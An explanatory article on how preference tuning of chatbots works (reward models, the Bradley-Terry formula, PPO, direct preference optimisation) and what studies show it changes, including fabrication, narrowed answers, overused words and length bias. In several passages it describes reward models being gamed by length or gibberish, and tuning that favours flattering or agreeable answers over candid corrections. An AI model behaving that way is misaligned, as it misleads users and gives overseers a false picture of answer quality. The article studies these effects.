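# Helpfulness, politeness and context-awareness as aims of preference tuning in chatbots such as ChatGPT

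## How preference tuning works

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models in stages. In the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of web pages and other writing. In a later, much smaller stage called preference tuning, developers show people two or more answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model so that answers of the preferred kind become more likely. People commonly credit preference tuning with making chatbots more helpful, more polite and better at using context.

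Helpfulness here means how far an answer serves what the user is trying to do. Politeness is wording that protects the other person's dignity and freedom of choice. Context-awareness means fitting the answer to the conversation so far, to what the user left unsaid, and to who the user is. An answer can do well on all three and still mislead, so we also need the terms accuracy and candour. Accuracy is whether the answer's claims about the world are true. Candour is telling the user what is true and relevant even when it is unwelcome. An accurate answer can still lack candour, as when a list of true compliments on a business plan leaves out that the plan's central assumption is wrong.

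### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training. Given a question, it continues the text in a likely way, which may not be an answer. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, continuing the request as if it were text on a random web page.

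In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a short piece of code and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without answering the question, which is a sensible continuation if the question comes from an exam paper. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story requests. The researchers chose these prompts to show this behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time.

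After the first stage of training, a model often already has the ability it needs, but that ability is hard to draw out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the later training as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, using less than 2% of the computing and data of the first stage. Ouyang and colleagues report that, for the largest model, the first stage took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work) and all later training took about 65.

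### Imitation

Explanations of preference tuning usually start with InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3. OpenAI (2022) reported in its ChatGPT launch post that it trained the chatbot using the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written. Training then made the model more likely to produce those answers. For ChatGPT, the trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model.

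Imitation gets a model to answer questions instead of continuing them, but it has limits. Good examples are expensive to write. In *Lecture 7* of a Stanford course on language processing, Yang adds that a request for a story has no single right answer to imitate, and that the training penalises every wrong word alike. If the example calls the television series *Avatar* a fantasy show, the model is penalised as much for the small slip of calling it an adventure show as for the plain error of calling it a musical. According to OpenAI's launch post, the ideal answer also depends on what the model knows, while the example reflects what its human author knew. Imitation may therefore teach a model to assert things for which it has no basis.

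### Ranking, and the Bradley-Terry formula

In the second step, people judge answers instead of writing them. A rater here is anyone who compares or scores answers for training or evaluation. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

Raters compare responses instead of giving each one a mark out of ten. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, an explainer by a company that hosts open models, gives the standard reason: people use scales differently, so their marks are noisy, and comparisons are more consistent. Raters still often disagree, however, and Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

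The pairs go into training a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number that predicts how much raters would like an answer. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to the raters' choices. If answer A has reward $r_A$ and answer B has reward $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

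The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. If the rewards are equal, it gives 50%. If A is one point ahead, the exponential term is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, and A wins 1/1.37 of the time, or 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of three gives 95%.

The raters' choices are known but the rewards are not, so training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives a high probability to the choices the raters made. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the reward model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31, with a larger correction, when the rater chose B.

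Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt affect a reward model's predictions. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set zero by convention at the average score of the contractors' own example answers. When they trained reward models on some raters' preferences and tested them on other raters' preferences, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time, close to the rate at which raters agreed with each other.

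### Reinforcement learning, and the price of drifting

In the third step, the chatbot is trained using the reward model. The chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the chatbot slightly towards answers that score well. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters influenced it only through the reward model. The second and third steps together are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can repeat them with new rankings of the improved model's answers, as OpenAI did several times for ChatGPT.

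The chatbot does not simply chase the highest reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the chatbot being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of the imitation step. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the frozen copy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight.

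For a single answer the charge is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. An answer exactly as likely as before costs nothing. One that has become a hundred times likelier costs 4.6$\beta$. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02, so that charge comes to about 0.09 points, and a lead of 0.09 points corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons. Their model could therefore move a long way for quite a small gain in predicted approval. (Their final version also had a third term, which kept some ordinary text prediction in the mix to protect the model's scores on standard language tests.)

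The penalty exists because the reward model is only a predictor, trained on answers roughly like the starting model's. Its scores are unreliable for answers that differ greatly from those. According to Hugging Face's explainer, training without the penalty can produce gibberish that scores well. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, since without it the chatbot may give only a few high-scoring ones.

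How strongly training pushes towards high reward and away from the starting behaviour is the optimisation pressure, and a lower $\beta$ means more of it. The objective has an exact solution that shows how steeply the pressure rises:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers start out equally likely, but one scores a point higher. With $\beta$ at 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. A finite training run only approaches these ratios, but a mild preference among raters can still become a fixed habit in the chatbot. OpenAI's launch post attributes ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and partly to over-optimisation. A mild preference for being agreed with could be amplified in the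 same way.

### Other ways to use preferences

**Direct preference optimisation.** The reinforcement learning step is expensive and hard to keep stable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip it by rearranging the exact solution above, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot's own probabilities. The rearranged formula contains one awkward quantity that nobody can compute cheaply, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between two answers. What remains is a penalty for each pair of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

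$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reducing it makes preferred answers likelier and rejected ones less likely, with the largest corrections on pairs that the model has in the wrong order. There is no separate reward model to train. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, the method did at least as well as PPO.

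**Feedback from AI raters.** A language model can also compare answers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used one to judge harm. Their chatbot wrote two answers to a provocative prompt, and a language model picked the better one according to a principle from a short list, the "constitution". The researchers combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a single reward model. With about ten written principles, they avoided collecting tens of thousands of human labels. Anyone can read the principles, though Bai and colleagues concede that automating decisions may also obscure how they are made.

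**Feedback from users' clicks.** Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a developer can train a reward model to predict the clicks. An advantage of clicks over raters' rankings is that they come from the person who asked. Raters have to guess what that person wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that raters may guess wrong. But users have usually seen only one answer, so they have nothing to compare it to, and they may have no way to check it.

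### What developers disclose

The tuning process is only partly public for current assistants. OpenAI named RLHF and PPO in its ChatGPT launch post, but the post now carries a note that ChatGPT has "evolved substantially" since 2022. According to Yang's slides, OpenAI and similar companies keep the data, training parameters and model size secret.

Anthropic has published somewhat more about Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and says that chats users have flagged with the thumbs buttons may also be used for training. The model's *System Card* (2026) adds that paid workers carry out "preference selection" and that the later training aims at the values in Claude's constitution. Neither the summary nor the card's short description of the training process names an algorithm or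 gives the number of comparisons or the share that came from people.

According to Yang's slides, nearly all openly released models use direct preference optimisation. This may be out of date, since the next slide covers a newer reinforcement learning method.

### One number for everything

All of these methods reduce an answer to a single number, including direct preference optimisation, which uses the chatbot's own probabilities to calculate the reward. For example, a user might ask whether a cover letter is ready to send. One answer curtly points out that the first paragraph names the wrong company, while another praises the letter and suggests a livelier ending. If a hurried rater prefers the second, the pair added to the training data records that preference but not the reason for it. The rater may have liked the tone or the suggestion, or may not have spotted the mistake.

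The reward model learns from many such pairs which qualities tend to make an answer preferred. Suppose it adds one point for warmth and subtracts half a point for missing an error. A warm answer that misses the error then scores half a point higher than a curt, correct one, which gives it a predicted win rate of 62%. Reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards answers like the warm one.

Developers sometimes collect the information needed to keep these qualities separate, but they don't always use it in training. InstructGPT's rating form had separate boxes for faults such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the reward model was trained only on the overall ranking. Bai and colleagues gathered judgements of helpfulness and harm separately, then merged them into one score. Such a score does not measure truth separately. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post for ChatGPT that there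 was "currently no source of truth" during reinforcement learning, so accuracy counted only to the extent that raters had noticed errors and marked answers down for them. The size of that penalty depended on the raters' instructions, and for InstructGPT's training data, Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

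## What preference tuning changes in a chatbot

The best-known evidence that preference tuning improves chatbots is a comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3. But InstructGPT had also been trained to imitate example responses, so the comparison measures the combined effect of imitation and preference tuning. To separate the two, OpenAI's tests also included a model that had the imitation training but no preference tuning. Its scores considerably change how much of the improvement can be attributed to preference tuning.

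### InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare InstructGPT's and GPT-3's answers to prompts from customers whose requests were not used in training. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A base model does better when the prompt shows it what kind of text to produce, so two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good set of examples to put before every request. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the better set 71 ± 4% of the time, compared with 85% when GPT-3 had no examples. On the Bradley-Terry scale, those win rates are leads of 0.9 and 1.7 points, so the examples closed about half the gap. The researchers also checked whether the result depended on their own raters or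 on prompts that suited InstructGPT. Raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Raters also found that InstructGPT more often kept to explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs, and less often missed the task altogether. It still made odd mistakes. It offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this kind of hedging came partly from the preference data, because they had told raters to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge.

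The rating form had no item for politeness. The closest item was whether an answer was inappropriate for a customer assistant, which would cover rudeness but also many other faults.

### What imitation had already done

OpenAI published scores for all three models, combining the different model sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After imitation | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |
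| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Made-up facts on closed tasks (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

Imitation accounted for about three-quarters of the gain in appropriateness and nearly all of the fall in toxicity, so preference tuning added little on the two measures closest to politeness.

Preference tuning added much more to overall appeal. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the imitation-only model of the same size in 73 ± 2% of comparisons, a lead of one point. This is the study's cleanest evidence that preference tuning made the model more helpful, at least in the raters' judgment.

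The last two rows of the table measure made-up facts on closed tasks and performance on TruthfulQA. In a closed task, such as summarising an article, the prompt supplies all the material, and a made-up fact is anything in the answer that the material does not contain. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. After imitation, the model made up far fewer facts on closed tasks but did no better on TruthfulQA. Preference tuning then doubled the TruthfulQA score but also more than doubled the rate of made-up facts.

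A more detailed breakdown by Ouyang and colleagues helps to explain this. They counted how many TruthfulQA answers were true, and how many were both true and informative. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest models scored as follows:

| | GPT-3 | After imitation | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 28% | 52% | 71% |
| True and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |

These figures differ from those in OpenAI's combined table, but both show the same jump at the last step. After imitation, about a quarter of all answers were true but uninformative, as "I have no comment" would be. After preference tuning, almost every true answer was also informative.

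A likely explanation is that imitation left the model noncommittal and preference tuning led it to give more definite answers. On TruthfulQA, a noncommittal answer earns no credit for being informative, so definite answers can score higher. On a closed task, the source already contains everything the answer needs, so a model that volunteers more has more chances to add something false. Ouyang and colleagues do not offer this explanation, though they note that the imitation-only model's low toxicity may reflect very short or degenerate answers. The common summary that InstructGPT roughly halved made-up facts is correct relative to GPT-3, but preference tuning increased them relative to the imitation-only model it started from.

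Preference tuning also made the model much more responsive to instructions, including instructions to be offensive. The researchers had the largest models continue passages of text, telling them in some runs to be respectful and in others to be biased, and used an automatic tool to score the results for toxicity. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how closely a model follows the instruction. The scores for the respectful and biased runs were 0.23 and 0.29 for GPT-3, 0.20 and 0.26 for the imitation-only model, and 0.20 and 0.40 for InstructGPT.

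The most relevant test of context-awareness was QuAC, in which a model answers a series of questions about a paragraph with the earlier questions and answers in view. The score measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3 scored 42.6, the imitation-only model 45.2 and InstructGPT 41.6. A version of InstructGPT trained without the added text prediction during reinforcement learning fell to 34.5. Part of that drop may come from longer answers, since extra words lower the overlap even when the answer is right. Still, these scores are not evidence that preference tuning taught InstructGPT to use earlier turns. Only about 8% of the customers' prompts were chats.

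### Style or ability

Researchers disagree about how deep these changes go. Some think tuning mostly selects a style of answering that the base model could already produce. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this view in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They recorded a tuned model's answers to 1,000 requests. Then, at each point in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token (a word or piece of a word) that the tuned model had chosen next.

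In Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, the tuned model chose the base model's first-choice token at 78% of positions and one of its top three at 92%. The tokens outside the top three mostly concerned style and safety, such as "Thank", "Hello", "Great" (as in "Great question"), "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Tokens that carried knowledge rarely changed. In the answer to a question about a dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" and the figures for its size were already the base model's first choices.

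If tuning mainly supplies a style, a prompt might be able to supply the same style. Lin and colleagues wrote a fixed prompt containing general instructions and three example answers in ChatGPT's style, and put it before every request to a base model. They scored the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. With this prompt, the base models matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B (tuned by imitation only) and Llama 2 70B (tuned by both imitation and RLHF).

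The token counts are weaker evidence than they look because a few tokens can decide what the rest of an answer contains. An answer that opens with "sorry" is likely to be a refusal, and one that opens with "Here are" is likely to be a list. The test also gives the base model the tuned model's opening, so high agreement after that point shows that the base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would have started one. Lin and colleagues found that the differences were largest in the first few tokens. They also found similar rates of shifted tokens, and similar words among them, in two pairs of models where the tuned version had been trained only by imitation. The study therefore describes tuning as a whole and does not show what the preference step contributed.

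The other view is that tuning changes what a model can do for a user. On DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers in a passage, InstructGPT kept most of GPT-3's ability, but tuning made that ability harder to use without examples in the prompt. Without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the imitation-only model 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. With four worked examples, the scores were 35.3, 35.9 and 33.3.

Recent work on open models gives a better test, because some developers now release the model after each training step. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models with public training data. They had each version answer every question 16 times. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts, and the finished reasoning model in 93%. Yet every version,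 including the base model, got 94% to 97% of the problems right at least once in 16 attempts. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the versions differed in reliability and that the base model already had the underlying capability.

For GSM8K, both views are partly right. The base model could already solve the problems, as the style view would predict. But someone who asks once and cannot check the answer benefits much more from a model that is right 93% of the time, and "style" describes that difference poorly. Very little of the gain came from preference tuning, however. The reasoning model reached 92% after imitating worked solutions from two stronger models, and the two later steps together added about one point. Scores on GSM8K can't rise much above 92%, so a harder test might show a larger contribution.

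### Less varied answers

A tuned chatbot tends to give similar answers when a user asks it the same question several times. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Other studies they cite instead attribute the loss of variety to direct preference optimisation for stories and to imitation for reasoning problems.

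Olmo 3 allows a comparison of the steps. After the base model, its developers trained two lines of models, called Think and Instruct. Both went through imitation, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Only the middle step is preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between the 16 answers to a prompt. Over 15 tasks, the changes as a percentage of the base model's variety were:

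| | Imitation | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The same kind of preference tuning reduced variety by 4 points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. Think had learned to imitate only two other models and had little variety left to lose, whereas Instruct had learned from a wider mix of sources. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the Instruct line started from the Think model after its imitation step, and the two lines used somewhat different preference pairs. Still, it shows that preference tuning can narrow the range of a model's answers considerably, and that imitation can narrow it more.

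The finished models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. In 16 attempts at a story, the base model produced the equivalent of about seven distinct stories, and each finished model produced fewer than three. In the Think line, the range of words and phrases even rose sharply. Another language model, acting as judge, chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. A finished model is therefore the better choice for a single story, but if asked for ten it will mostly produce variations on the same few.

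Some of the lost variety was mistakes. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone. On a test of following instructions, 83% remained, so most of the variety lost there was in answers that were just as good. Karouzos and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues, in which preference-tuned models gave more varied answers than models without preference tuning when only high-quality answers were counted. Questions about contested values may have no single correct answer, and the finished Instruct model's answers to them became more alike in the positions they took as well as in their phrasing. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists narrower output among the known limitations of RLHF, along with a possible loss of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often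 it is right.

### Overused words

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed words such as "delve" and "intricate" appearing much more often in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such habits in Llama 3.2, a later Meta model. They gave the base model and the finished chat model the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and had each model write the rest. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the finished model used it 51 times. For "underscore" as a verb, the rates were 4 and 125. The finished model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and all but one of these were also more frequent in its text than in the human-written abstracts.

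The finished model had been through both imitation and preference tuning, so this comparison cannot show which was responsible. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters prefer such words. They produced pairs of abstracts on the same subject and of about the same length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks, they had about 4,000 choices. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

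That preference is very slight, equal to a reward lead of 0.096 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Under the exact solution of the training objective, it would still make the favoured text 2.6 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.1, and about 120 times as likely at InstructGPT's value of 0.02. The lead is for a whole abstract containing many such words, so no single word would gain that much. Participants also did not like every word on the list. They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", even though that word had grown more than any other. In an earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward found signs that raters treat "delve" differently from other such words, and they suggest that people have learned to associate it with chatbots.

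The experiment makes preference tuning a plausible cause but does not prove that it was the cause in Llama. The two versions of an abstract may also have differed in ways other than vocabulary, such as sentence structure. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may favour these words because people skimming unfamiliar text take them as a sign of quality.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward meant to encourage the style of "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for the chatbot. Use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of all answers but two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without creature words, it found that the reward favoured those with creature words in 76% of the datasets it checked. The habit then spread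 to answers written without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI does not say whether the reward was based on raters' comparisons, so the case shows how a reward can create a verbal habit but not that people's preferences created this one.

### Which changes belong to preference tuning

The strongest evidence comes from models that developers saved just before the preference step. On that evidence, preference tuning made InstructGPT more appealing to raters and more likely to follow instructions and give a definite answer, but it also led the model to make up more facts on closed tasks. In Olmo 3, it reduced the variety of responses by an amount that depended on the earlier training. InstructGPT's last step also included some ordinary text prediction, but a version trained without it improved just as much on TruthfulQA, so the preference data are the more likely cause of that gain.

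The evidence on vocabulary and polite openings comes from finished models, so imitation could explain either. For politeness as a whole, the closest result that isolates preference tuning is the two-point gain in appropriateness for a customer assistant. For context-awareness, the only such result is a drop in the QuAC score.

Even saved models are becoming harder to interpret, because developers now use one chatbot's output as example answers for the next. The imitation data for Olmo 3's Instruct line included answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the imitation data for GPT-5.5, a model that never had the Nerdy setting. A habit that starts with one model's rewards can therefore reach the next model through imitation, and someone comparing the second model's training steps would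 attribute the habit to imitation alone.

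## What counts as helpful to a rater

OpenAI told the raters who ranked answers for InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness first, so what the model learned depended on how they interpreted "helpful". The word can mean doing what the user asked, doing what the user meant, satisfying the user now, or leaving the user better off, and an answer can do one of these but fail at another.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay the night before it is due. A chatbot that does exactly what the student asked will correct only the spelling. But people often say "spelling" when they mean any small slip, so the student may also want the apostrophes fixed. A few polished sentences and a compliment would probably please the student most. And if the essay answers a different question from the one the teacher set, the student would be better off knowing, even if the news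 is unwelcome.

Raters can check whether an answer did what the user asked by rereading the request, but they have to guess what the user meant, since the user is a stranger. They can use their own reaction to the answer to judge whether the user would be satisfied. They never find out whether the answer left the user better off, because that depends on what happens afterwards, such as the mark a student's essay gets.

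### What OpenAI asked raters to look for

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave raters for InstructGPT's final evaluation, which compared the finished models. Raters had to judge whether each answer was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful answer followed the user's intention and helped with the task. It used clear language, answered the question the user meant to ask even if they worded it wrongly, and did not ramble or repeat the question. It also allowed for users outside the United States, for whom "football" may not mean American football.

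Another item concerned invented context, which an answer should include only when the task clearly calls for it. If a user asks for a polite reply to an email, the answer should not claim that the user can't come but is free next weekend, though it can make up whatever it needs for an email to Socrates.

Most of these items are about what the user meant, and raters often had to guess. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the ranking data, and raters labelled about 8% of the prompts ambiguous. One of the sample prompts OpenAI made up to resemble real requests is just "start with where". Checking whether an answer did what the user asked was easier, at least for the roughly one quarter of prompts with explicit constraints.

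The published list doesn't mention the user's longer-term interests under helpfulness. The closest items come under the other two headings, truthfulness (not misleading the user) and harmlessness (not giving bad real-world advice). How much those interests counted therefore depended on how raters weighed helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness.

### A trade-off that OpenAI reversed

OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, raters could still prefer a more helpful answer, but only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice, therapy or a loan application.

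OpenAI's instructions to raters include the example question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" Clinton has never been in jail, and OpenAI told raters that an answer should correct the premise, not reply that the reason isn't totally clear. By that standard, a single line stating that she has never been to jail is better than an answer that opens with "It's not totally clear" and continues with a well-written paragraph about the controversy over her emails.

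In the final evaluation, B is the default choice because it is more truthful, and A can win only by meeting all three conditions. A may meet two of them, since a rater might find it much more helpful for the background it supplies, and a question about a politician's past is probably not high-stakes. But A leaves the user with a false belief about what she asked. That is more than a slight loss of truth, so A fails the third condition and B wins.

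Suppose instead that A says Clinton has never been to jail and that the user may be thinking of the FBI's investigation of her emails, which ended without charges, but A gets the year of the investigation wrong. This version is much more helpful than B and only slightly less accurate, so a rater following the rule would choose it.

When helpfulness comes first, as in the training data, the original version of A has a better chance of being chosen. A rater who thinks being helpful means answering the question the user asked could prefer a full paragraph to a flat contradiction. A rater who thinks about what the user needed to know would still choose B. As with the cover letter, the ranking doesn't show which idea of helpfulness the rater used.

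Ouyang and colleagues write that they were looking for ways to put truth or harmlessness first in some cases during training, mainly by having the model refuse certain requests. One difficulty they saw was that applications carry different risks, so developers would probably want to adjust what a model refuses. Another was that a model that learns to refuse may start turning down innocent requests.

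The reversal makes InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 somewhat more impressive, because raters in the final evaluation applied a stricter standard of truth than the one used for the training data. It also means that the reward model was trained on rankings that could place a false but helpful answer above a true but less helpful one.

### What other developers asked for

Anthropic gave its raters less guidance in 2022, leaving much to their overall judgement and comparing the assistant to a friend or an expert. That comparison may cover more than OpenAI's list, since a good friend who read the essay would mention that it missed the question. But raters have to imagine the friend, and some will imagine one who offers reassurance instead.

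Meta's definition of helpfulness for Llama 2 (2023) stayed closer to the request. Raters judged how well an answer fulfilled the user's request and supplied the requested information. They judged safety separately, and Meta trained a second reward model on those judgements. The definition of helpfulness covers what the user asked for and, read generously, what the user meant, but not whether the request was a good idea.

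Both companies had raters write their own requests before choosing between the answers, so the raters had to guess less about what the user meant. But a rater who is paid to invent a request has less at stake than someone with a real problem, and will probably never act on the advice.

In Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, raters score each answer separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Developers can then see that an answer scored well on helpfulness but badly on correctness, which a ranking wouldn't show, and decide how much each score should count. But raters still decide for themselves what earns a high score for helpfulness, so developers can't tell from the scores which meaning each rater had in mind.

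Some instructions favour longer answers. Under the rubric for Safe RLHF-V (2025), a project on chatbots that handle images as well as text, brief answers cannot score high for helpfulness. Under OpenAI's instructions, raters would mark down a rambling answer but not a short one that completed the task. When a model trained on raters' scores is wordy, the rubric may be as much the cause as the raters' own taste.

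### Longer answers

Raters lean towards longer answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer was preferred in three collections of comparisons. The figure was 56% in a collection of people's judgements of answers to general questions, 60% in one that used upvotes on technical questions, and 63% in one where a language model had written one answer in each pair to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

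Even a slight preference for longer answers, such as 56%, can have a large effect on a reward model. On the general questions, the trained reward model picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would have achieved about half of that advantage over chance. The reward model's scores also correlated strongly with length (0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match).

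Singhal and colleagues then used this reward model to further train a chatbot that had already been trained by imitation. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after this training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the technical questions, about half of the gain remained, perhaps because those answers were already close to the maximum length.

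Next they threw the reward model out and replaced it with a formula that looked only at length:

$$r = 1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

Here $L$ is the target length, set at 156 tokens for the general questions. An answer of that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5. The chatbot trained on this formula beat the imitation-only model in 56% of comparisons, and the chatbot trained with the real reward model beat it in 58%. On the artificial pairs, the figures were 64% and 63%, respectively.

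These results don't establish that preference tuning teaches only length. The judges were language models used in place of people, and they may have favored longer answers, but length alone did not determine their choices. The longest of eight answers from the imitation-only model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained chatbot. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged empty repetition, so the chatbot had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text. Its longer answers may well have been more informative. The models were small and date from 2023, so the exact figures are of historical interest.

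The more lasting result is about how reward models come to depend on length. The researchers tracked the reward model's confidence through training and found that it stayed low on most pairs. When confidence was high, the model nearly always scored the longer answer higher, and most of its high-confidence mistakes were on pairs where the raters had preferred the shorter one. Length is easy to detect and predicts the rater's choice slightly better than chance, while the correctness of an explanation is much harder to learn from the same pairs.

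One remedy is to discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked very well for the technical questions. The resulting chatbot gave shorter answers than the model it started from, and the simulated raters preferred its answers to those of ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. For the general questions, the reward model was then only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. On the artificial pairs, it still favoured longer answers after balancing.

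### Lists, jargon and refusals

Formatting itself affects which answer raters choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

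Answers with lists might also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't show that raters liked the lists or the jargon themselves. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, had three people judge each pair, and compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models trained on the same collection.

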